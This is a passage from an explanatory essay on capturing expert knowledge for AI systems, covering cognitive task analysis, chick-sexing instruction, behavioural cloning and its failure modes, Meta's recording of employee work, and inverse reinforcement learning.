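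Asking experts to explain their work while they do it can also interfere with the work. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people who were working on insight problems, which are puzzles whose answer tends to come suddenly. Those who had to describe their strategies then solved fewer problems than those who did something unrelated during the break. This is weak evidence about a surgeon doing a routine operation, but it is a reason to record some of the work without commentary.

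### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons learn procedures largely from other surgeons' descriptions, so omissions matter a great deal in their training. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in many fields often leave out critical information about their judgements, analysis and decisions. These are harder to see than hand movements, so a trainee who watches the procedure may miss them too.

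The usual explanation is that years of practice make a skill automatic. Arab and colleagues give the example of someone learning to ride a bicycle, who becomes less able to explain how to ride as their riding improves. Researchers who study medical training have suggested that experienced doctors may leave out half or more of the steps when they teach a procedure.

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for finding what is missing from an expert's account of a skill. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several, including watching experts at work, having them think aloud, asking probing questions to jog their memory, and going back over critical incidents. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a direct test of how much experts leave out when they teach. The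 researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, then used cognitive task analysis to interview them about the same operation.

Studies like this calculate the percentage of missing steps against a list that is treated as complete. If that list comes from interviews, a step that no expert mentions isn't counted as missing, so the true omission rate could be higher than the reported one. The reported rate could also overstate the practical loss, if trainees already know some of the missing steps or could easily work them out.

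Another approach is to give experts a list and ask them to correct it. *‘Making the Implicit Explicit’* reports a survey of this kind on caesarean sections in South Africa. In the first of three rounds, the experts rated steps on a prepared list and could suggest others. Twenty-nine experts took part in at least one round, and most had done more than 1,000 of the operations. They eventually recommended 66 steps, 28 of them essential. Recognising a step on a list is easier than recalling it unaided, so experts should forget fewer steps with this method. But a step missing from the list will probably be left out if none of the experts thinks of it.

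The list also records what one group of specialists recommends. Specialists in another country might recommend different steps, and the South African specialists might change their minds. A hospital that adopts the list therefore still needs someone with what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, who keeps up with the profession and can tell when a step is out of date.

### Do more experts help?

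Different experts forget different things, so it makes sense to ask several. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each expert mentions any given step with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the others. The chance that a single expert leaves out a particular step is 0.7, and the chance that n experts all leave it out is 0.7ⁿ. The expected share that at least one of them mentions is therefore

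coverage = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

Three experts would cover about 66 percent of the steps and six about 88 percent.

This calculation is too optimistic if experts omit the same things for the same reason. Suppose that 40 of the 100 steps have become so automatic that no expert mentions them, and that each expert has a 50 percent chance of mentioning each of the other 60. A single expert still mentions 30 steps on average, but adding experts now helps much less.

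| Number of experts | Steps covered if omissions are independent | Steps covered if everyone omits the same 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| 15 | 99.5 | 60.0 |

The interviewer cannot find the missing 40 steps by comparing the experts' answers. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The interviewer can apply the same method to steps. If two experts mention 30 steps each and 15 are the same, the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. This is the correct number of steps that experts are able to mention, but it leaves out the 40 that they can't.

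Many interviewers stop when new interviews no longer add anything, a point they call saturation. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15 experts, but lets saturation guide the number. In the right-hand column of the table, the interviews would reach saturation well before the fifteenth expert, with 40 percent of the task still missing. The framework partly addresses this by having interviewers go through the procedure step by step and ask about missing information, errors and examples of poor performance. These questions can prompt experts to mention steps they would otherwise all have left out.

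Chao and Salvendy (1994) measured how the share of procedural knowledge collected grows with the number of experts, using diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks. Extra experts added knowledge, with diminishing returns. This doesn't show which column of the table is closer to the truth, because returns diminish in both. Even under full independence, the second expert adds 21 steps and the sixth only 5. To choose between the columns, we would need to know whether the total levels off below 100 percent of the task, which requires a separate list of what the task involves.

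One way to get such a list is to watch experts at work and note what they do but never mention. Recordings can also help, although they have gaps too. Another way is to have a beginner follow the written instructions exactly. The beginner will get stuck at a missing step, whereas a second expert may do it without noticing that it isn't on the page.

### Sexing chicks

Hatcheries that supply egg producers need to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, because it costs money to feed males, which will never lay. The visible difference in a day-old chick is the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead inside its vent. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and that they look at the chick and see that it is male or female.

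Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers see. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals without working out how the sexes differ. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the difference.

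Carlson told the researchers where to look, and they worked out the rule themselves, so the written procedure came from both an expert and outsiders.

The researchers wrote a one-page instruction sheet, with words and small drawings, for telling male chicks from female ones. The sheet explains how to find the bead and describes male beads as round, "like a ball or watermelon", and female beads as pointed or flat. Reading it took about a minute. The researchers tested it on students and staff at two universities who had no experience with chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures twice, and only one group read the sheet in between.

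| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | not tested again |

The beginners also started making the same mistakes as the professionals. Before the beginners read the sheet, how hard they found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82.

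This is strong evidence that a short text can carry a large part of a skill that seemed impossible to put into words. It doesn't show that a minute's reading is enough to do the job, and the researchers think it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals at work. The test used pictures, so nobody had to hold a live chick and open its vent without hurting it. With a live chick, professionals can also squeeze gently to make the bead change shape, and none of them had reported seeing pictures of this kind before. T. H. Canfield, who published the pictures in *Poultry Science*, had created them to show rare and difficult types. Adjusted for how common each type is, the scores were about 90 percent for the instructed beginners and 84 percent for the professionals, who reach more than 99 percent at work.

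The experiment has other weaknesses. The two groups of beginners came from different universities and were not randomly assigned. The paper says each group was half of 36 people, but it gives the size of the group without instructions as 16. More importantly, the researchers found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the sheet might work less well on pictures that neither they nor Carlson had seen.

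The last few percentage points of accuracy matter in this trade. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. A beginner who reached 90 percent accuracy with the instruction sheet would have lost an average of two to three cents per chick.

The professionals estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95 percent and a little over three years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types in which the bead doesn't show the usual difference. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types could speed up training, since a trainee could study in an afternoon what might take months to come across in a hatchery. The album would still be a written record, but it would contain examples instead of rules.

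Experts can also share a blind spot. All five professionals misjudged the same picture, which showed a female whose bead looked rounded from the camera's angle. If each had a 28 percent chance of misjudging any picture, independently of the others, all five would misjudge a particular picture less than once in 500 times. They all got it wrong for the same reason, so a larger panel of sexers would probably not have helped.

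### Interviews by language models

Good interviews take a lot of time. The surgical framework allows roughly three to six months for its cognitive task analysis. A language model could interview far more experts by talking to many at once, but the coverage table shows that adding experts may not help much by itself. How the model questions them probably matters more.

The experiments above suggest how a model should interview Dana. It could show her real tickets and ask what she would do with each, then change one detail and ask again, because people who can't state a rule can often respond to a case. It could ask her to highlight the words that worry her in a polite ticket, as Biederman and Shiffrar had Carlson circle the bead. It could also compare her explanations with what she did on earlier tickets and ask about any mismatches. If it only asked her to describe her process, it would get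 the sort of answer that the sugar factory's players gave.

A capable model's knowledge of customer support can be a disadvantage when it interviews Dana, because it may fill a gap in her account with a sensible guess without detecting the omission. The guess will often be right, but if it is wrong, the instructions will read just as smoothly, and Dana may approve them because she overlooks the same gap.

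Zhou and colleagues are optimistic that experts can put tacit judgement into written skills for agents. They mention doctors writing up their diagnostic experience and engineers writing up how they troubleshoot. These examples are plausible, but they don't measure how much of the judgement survives. The test from the sugar factory would work here too. Researchers could have a model interview experts, give the resulting instructions to beginners or to another model, and compare their results with the experts' own on cases that the interviews didn't cover. They could do the same with instructions that the experts wrote alone, to see whether the interview added anything.

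## How does a system learn by copying logged behaviour?

An interview can miss whatever Dana has stopped noticing. Behavioural cloning learns from her past tickets, so it can pick up habits she couldn't have listed. However, a clone can end up in situations Dana never faced, and the log may omit the reason for a decision or contain a misleading clue to it.

### From a log to a policy

Engineers could clone Dana in four steps:

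1. Decide what to record. The situation might be the text of the ticket, the customer's plan and the time of day. The action might be the team she chose and whether she marked the ticket urgent.
2. Pair each situation in the log with the action Dana took.
3. Train a model to give high probabilities to those actions.
4. Run the model on new tickets and act on its predictions.

A poor choice at step 1 can make the later steps fail. *Learning to play Operation Lucid from human expert games* covers a game with too many possible moves for standard methods. The researchers first tried a program that looked up similar positions in a database of expert games and imitated the moves, but the results were disappointing. They got encouraging results from neural networks after sorting the moves into a few categories by intent and describing groups of units by a few relevant features.

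Step 3 looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

For every logged decision, the sum includes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the expert did. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a model gives Dana's choices on three tickets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.045. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would double the product, as would raising the 0.5 all the way to 1. Training therefore gains most from improving the model's worst predictions.

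Language models learn from text in the same way. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

At step 4, the model returns a probability for each action. A program can either pick an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. Which method it uses matters a lot when the experts make mistakes.

### How small errors add up

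If a clone sends one ticket to the wrong team, the next ticket is usually unaffected. But when a clone flies a plane or works through a long series of forms, each action helps create the next situation, so one mistake can lead to situations the log doesn't cover.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the clone makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps while it is in the kinds of situation the expert met. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it spends 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off course on average. If its first mistake leaves it lost for good, the chance that it is lost at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of steps off course is

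(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

| Steps in the task | Mistakes per step | Steps off course if it recovers at once | Steps off course if it is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |

When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the time that a system trained on logged behaviour spends off course. The system has twice as many chances to make a mistake, and a mistake leaves it off course for about twice as many steps.

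Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this growth. If T is the number of steps, ε is the clone's error rate in the expert's situations, and no step can cost more than 1, then

clone's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

For 100 steps at a 1 percent error rate, the bound T²ε is 100 wasted steps, which is uninformative because a clone can't waste more than that. At 0.1 percent the bound is 10, and the clone in the table that never recovers once it gets lost wastes about 5.

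### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

One remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the situations where the clone ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the situations it gets into.
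3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering. Giving an ordinary clone more of the expert's laps didn't improve it, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, about 1,000 data points. The clone trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

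In Super Mario Bros., ordinary clones often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right next to one. DAgger put the clone in that position and recorded what the expert would do there.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the clone's expected extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the clone's error rate in the situations it encounters itself. If recovery takes five steps, a clone with a 1 percent error rate wastes about five steps in 100. Some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

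DAgger also needs an expert throughout training. Dana would have to keep answering questions about tickets the clone had mishandled, which gives up much of the convenience of learning from a log.

### When longer tasks are no harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that whether cloning suits long tasks depends on how one trains the clone. The T²ε bound, which suggests that cloning is a bad choice for such tasks, comes from an older analysis that counts the share of steps on which the clone disagrees with the expert. The paper instead analyses training on the sum of logarithms given above. Over a whole run, that sum tracks the probability of the expert's entire sequence of choices, so maximising it fits complete runs as well as separate steps.

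For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the gap between the expert's expected reward and the clone's is at most roughly

R × log|Π| / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, log|Π| is about 13.8, so 1,400 demonstrations bring the gap down to about 1 percent of R, ignoring a constant factor. This holds whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 10,000.

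The table above is still correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays fixed as the task gets longer. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples to learn from, and under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, these lower the error rate enough to offset the effect of the longer task.

Those assumptions are fairly demanding. The total reward must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a solution to a maths problem is scored only as right or wrong. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the number of steps, and the gap grows in proportion to R. The clone must also apply what it learns at one step to the others, rather than learning a separate policy for each. And one of the candidate policies must match the expert, which may be impossible if the expert has information the clone lacks.

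In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap did not grow with the length of the task. The experts were trained programs, not people. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning probably becomes unstable in practice and that questioning the expert probably helps, but they think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

Noise in the demonstrations is one possible explanation. An expert who slips on 5 percent of steps completes 100 steps without a slip only 0.6 percent of the time. If each slip takes the run down a different path, hardly any of the logs cover the later stages of a flawless run. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the number of logs a clone needs to match a slip-free expert grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can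 ask the same error-prone expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows at most with the square of the length. They also trained language models on arithmetic and school maths problems, using other models as the experts. Copying logs and questioning the expert worked about equally well with a clean expert, but questioning worked much better with a noisy one.

Robots have a further problem, because a clone can choose exactly the same item from a menu as the expert, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. The proof uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections.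 The clone can't tell which one it is in, and a correction that would steady one may destabilise the other.

This is a worst case, and simple changes can help. The clone can predict several actions at a time and carry them all out before taking a new observation, or the expert data can be collected from a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both kinds of change. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can always avoid the exponential growth using demonstrations alone.

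### Reasons that are not in the log

Suppose the log has 1,000 tickets that read "I can't log in", and Dana marked 200 of them urgent because her status page showed an outage at the time. The log doesn't include the status page, so a clone can at best learn that such tickets are urgent 20 percent of the time. It will mark an arbitrary fifth of them urgent if it draws its actions at random, and none if it always takes the most probable action.

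A million more tickets would only make the 20 percent figure more precise. DAgger wouldn't solve the problem either, because Dana would again look at her status page before answering, and the clone still wouldn't see it.

In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each move. The clone had only features of the last four images and a record of recent actions. With DAgger, it travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Some of the shortfall may come from the missing information, but the clone was also a very simple model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

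Logs that omit the reasons for behaviour can mislead people, too. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. She often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English, but the tracked figures didn't show this. A model trained to schedule appointments from the same figures wouldn't learn it either.

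Recording more of what the expert sees would fix the problem with Dana's status page, but extra information can also make a clone worse.

### Clues that only accompany the action

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera inside a car that films both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on these images can predict braking very well from the light alone, without paying attention to pedestrians. On the road it won't brake until the light comes on, and the light won't come on until it brakes. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrians, so it drives better.

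This is called *causal confusion*, or causal misidentification, because the clone mistakes an effect of the action for its cause. It could easily happen at the ticket desk. Suppose the software starts a countdown clock when Dana marks a ticket urgent, and the log stores each ticket as it looked afterwards. The clone would learn that tickets with a running clock are urgent. New tickets have no clock, so it would never mark one urgent.

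The brake light is a made-up example, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from another team that trained two clones to drive in a realistic video game. The clones were identical except that one also received a history of the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen expert driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
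| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The clone with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Engineers usually check a model by testing its predictions on data held back from training, and here that test would have led them to pick the wrong clone. The false clue works just as well in the held-back data because the expert was driving there too.

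The misleading clue is often the expert's own previous action, a pattern that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a clone can predict the driver's next action well by repeating the last one. Recordings of computer work are likely to have the same problem, since a cursor moving right is usually still moving right a fraction of a second later.

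More demonstrations sometimes help. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks, some clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well as before, and others failed completely. DAgger can also help, since the clone's own mistakes break the link between the misleading clue and the right action, but it may require asking the expert many questions. De Haan and colleagues needed far fewer questions because they trained one network that can work from any subset of the inputs, then asked the expert only about situations where the subsets led to different actions. When no expert was available, they ran policies that used different subsets and compared their scores.

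### Doing better than the experts

A system trained to copy experts' logged choices will also copy their mistakes, though it can avoid most of them if different experts make different mistakes.

If ten chess players face the same position, four might find the best move while the other six each make a different blunder. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 10 percent. A program that draws moves at random in these proportions plays the best move 40 percent of the time, as the group did, but one that always takes the most probable move plays the best move every time. This works like a vote in which the most common choice wins, even without a majority.

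Programs usually control this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 40 to 73 percent, and close to zero, the program is almost certain to choose that move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained to imitate chess players could outplay them. They used games from the chess site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games, and trained separate models on players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The models received only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above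 anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

The models' ratings come from games against a chess engine, so comparing them with human ratings is a little rough. Still, a gain of several hundred points for the weakest group is hard to explain by this difference. Much of the gain seems to come from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

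Low temperature works only if the players make different mistakes. If the six players in the example had all made the same blunder, the program would make it every time, much as all five professional chick sexers misjudged the same picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players in its training data shared mistakes. In common positions, they chose less varied moves than the weaker groups did. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas 1500 players may share weaknesses. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only three groups to compare.

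Experts can also make up for each other's gaps. If Dana is good at billing tickets and a colleague is good at login problems, a system that copies both could be good at both, as long as the mistakes each makes outside their own area are scattered. If Dana sends every login problem to the same wrong team, her mistakes won't cancel out.

This also depends on what the log contains. Dana puts tickets in the general queue on Friday afternoons because she is tired. If the log includes the time of day and the day of the week, a clone can learn to do the same. If it doesn't, her Friday choices are a small minority of the examples for each kind of ticket, and sampling at a low temperature removes them. Leaving out the time and day therefore helps the clone, unlike leaving out the status page, which hurts it.

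These results are compatible with the finding that noisy demonstrations can make cloning exponentially harder, because the two lines of work treat the amount of data differently. Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited data that covers every situation, so the clone can always find the most common action. Sriraman and colleagues study how many logs it takes to cover a long task when the expert's slips keep leading to different situations. A billion chess games cover the openings thoroughly, but a company's records of a rare 200-step procedure may barely cover its last steps.

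Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing noise and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. The clone combines good decisions that people already make and makes them more consistently than any one person does.

### Recording people at work

Meta records its employees' computer work with software called the Model Capability Initiative. iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* reports that one aim was to improve the company's models at tasks they performed poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

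The software records clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. A click is hard to interpret without a record of what was on the screen, so the snapshots help explain why the person clicked. They also make the recordings more intrusive, because a screen can show private messages or a customer's details. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content but didn't specify what it would exclude.

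Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a further plan in which agents do most of the work and employees direct and correct them. According to iTnews, he wanted the agents to detect on their own where people had stepped in and learn from those corrections. This resembles DAgger because the corrections would come from situations that the agent's own actions had led to. Bosworth was describing a goal and didn't explain how the training would work. At launch, Meta explained why such recordings should help but gave no measurements of agents trained on them. The recordings seem most likely to help with menus and shortcuts, where the relevant information is on the screen, and less likely to help with decisions that depend on conversations away from the computer.

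Many employees objected. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, cites a BBC report that a petition against the programme had gathered more than 1,500 signatures by early June 2026. Meta then allowed staff to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or to request an exemption. The security investigation and the planned pause followed later that month.

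Meta said it would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. Employees still may not be able to agree freely to take part, because the company was planning to cut 10 percent of its workforce from 20 May and was asking staff to help build agents that would do much of their work. The programme covers employees in the United States. Legal scholar Valerio De Stefano, cited by The Decoder, warns that such practices would probably break European data protection law.

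A company's promise about how it will use its logs is also reliable only if the company controls them. Bussewitz describes an investigation by three American universities, which found that some common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Those programs are for monitoring staff, not training agents, but a company that records work to train agents would hold similar data, and often much more of it.

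Other companies ask for the products of work instead. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, OpenAI was reported in January 2026 to be asking contractors to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs, after removing confidential material. The contractor must judge what a former employer would consider confidential, and the employer may never learn of the upload. A finished spreadsheet contains the result but not the actions that produced it, so it isn't a demonstration in the sense used here. A model can learn from it what good work looks like, but has to work out for itself how to produce it.

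## Can a system learn what the expert is aiming at?

A program that clones a taxi driver's behaviour might learn to turn right at a certain junction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a turn like this to contrast cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward behind the turn. Suppose the driver turns right because it is the quickest way to the station, and roadworks then close that road. A program that has learned the goal of reaching the station quickly can plan another route, but the clone has no record of what the driver does when the road is shut.

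Inverse reinforcement learning needs more than a log, though. Unlike basic cloning, it generally needs either a model of what each action leads to or a chance to try actions out. To find another way to the station, for example, the program needs information about where the roads go.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards because they can be hard to specify by hand. A driver balances speed, distance from other cars, pedestrian safety and much else, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could write those weights down.

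### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng's method starts from a list of *features*, which are measurable things the expert might care about, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane and whether it is hitting another car. The method assumes that the reward for a situation s is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that measures how much the driver likes or dislikes that feature. The average reward over a drive then depends only on the weights and the average value of each feature. If a program spends as much time in the right-hand lane as the expert and collides as rarely, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so it can do as well as the expert without knowing them.

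The method works in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and measure its average features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and measure its averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead.

A person can then choose among the policies, or the program can mix them at random in proportions that match the expert's averages.

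In an invented example with two features, an expert driver spends 60 percent of the time in the right-hand lane, moves out of it to avoid slower cars, and never hits anyone.

| Round | Weight on right lane | Weight on colliding | Best policy for these weights | Time in right lane | Time colliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Weaves about | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | Stays in the right lane and hits whatever is there | 100% | 10% |
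| 2 | 0 | −1 | Drives off the road to avoid everyone | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | Keeps right but moves out to avoid cars | 60% | 0% |

After round 3 the program's averages match the expert's, so it stops. But the expert's weights may differ from the program's. In this example, any collision penalty more than four times the reward for the right lane produces the same driving, so the demonstrations fit a driver who mildly dislikes crashes as well as one who would do almost anything to avoid them.

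Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a simulator, on a motorway where their car was faster than all the others. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the learned policies imitated every style. Two of the demonstrations each spent 6 percent of the time in collisions, so collisions alone would not have distinguished them. In one, the driver kept off the road but came back onto it to hit cars, and the method gave collisions the largest weight reported for that style (0.108). In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, and the method gave collisions almost no weight (0.009, against 0.813 for being in the middle lane). These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees only the performance of the policy, not the weights.

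In another test, on a large grid with hidden rewards, Abbeel and Ng's method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simple ways of imitating the expert. The comparison slightly favours their method, because it had a model of how the grid worked and could calculate the best policy exactly, while one of the imitators moved at random whenever it reached a square the expert hadn't visited.

### Experts who don't always do the same thing

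Real drivers vary their routes between the same two places, so there may be no single set of weights that makes their choices both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every route a probability:

P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

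Many patterns of route choice would match the drivers' average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one whose probabilities are most spread out (the one with the greatest entropy), because it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. The exponential formula follows from that choice. A program learns the weights by adjusting them until the logged routes are as probable as possible.

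The researchers had GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then gave the program the start and destination of trips it had not seen and asked for the most likely route. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 percent of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route. Other ways of inferring rewards from the same data scored between 75.3 and 77.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from inferring what drivers prefer, and only about one percentage point came from the researchers' formula.

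### What 73 percent doesn't reveal

Suppose an experienced driver takes route A on 73 percent of trips and route B on 27 percent. Under the exponential formula, dividing one probability by the other removes Z and leaves

e^(reward of A − reward of B) = 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7

so the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce these choices, but so would 101 and 100, and no number of further trips could show which is right.

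This doesn't matter for choosing a route, because adding 100 to every reward changes no decision. A bigger problem is that the figure doesn't show why the driver prefers one route. Suppose route A is free, takes ten minutes less than route B and runs along a river, while route B has a two-dollar toll. The driver might lose 0.5 units of reward per dollar spent and not care about time, or lose 0.1 units per minute of travel and not care about money. Either would produce a difference of exactly 1, as would an equal mixture of the two, or a liking for rivers worth 1 unit.

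These explanations make different predictions if the toll changes:

| What the driver cares about | Chance of route A at the current toll | If B becomes free | If B's toll rises to four dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the toll | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Only the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Half each | 73% | 62% | 82% |

A clone trained on the log would keep choosing A 73 percent of the time in every column, since the toll never varied in its data. If the driver cares only about time, the clone would be right, but only by luck. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better than the clone here only if it infers the right explanation. If it attributes the driver's choices to the toll when the driver cared about time, it will do worse.

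The 73 percent figure also combines how much the driver prefers route A with how reliably the driver acts on that preference. A driver who strongly prefers A but often misses the turn could produce the same log as one who mildly prefers it and never misses the turn.

### Telling aims from mistakes

The early method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumed that the expert makes no mistakes. Even then, many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any expert. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the expert's action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small, simple ones. These are sensible ways to break a tie, but they aren't evidence about the expert. The exponential formula rules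 out zero rewards for the driver above, because they would predict a 50–50 split, but it leaves the tie between tolls and time unresolved.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program meant only to imitate can use a false reward if it leads to good imitation. But a false reward is no use to people who want to know what the expert cares about.

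Skalse and Abate also worry about the assumptions these programs make about people. Most treat a person as optimal apart from random slips, but people's errors are not random. For example, people often overvalue the immediate future, which makes their plans inconsistent, and they treat risk differently from someone who simply maximises average reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

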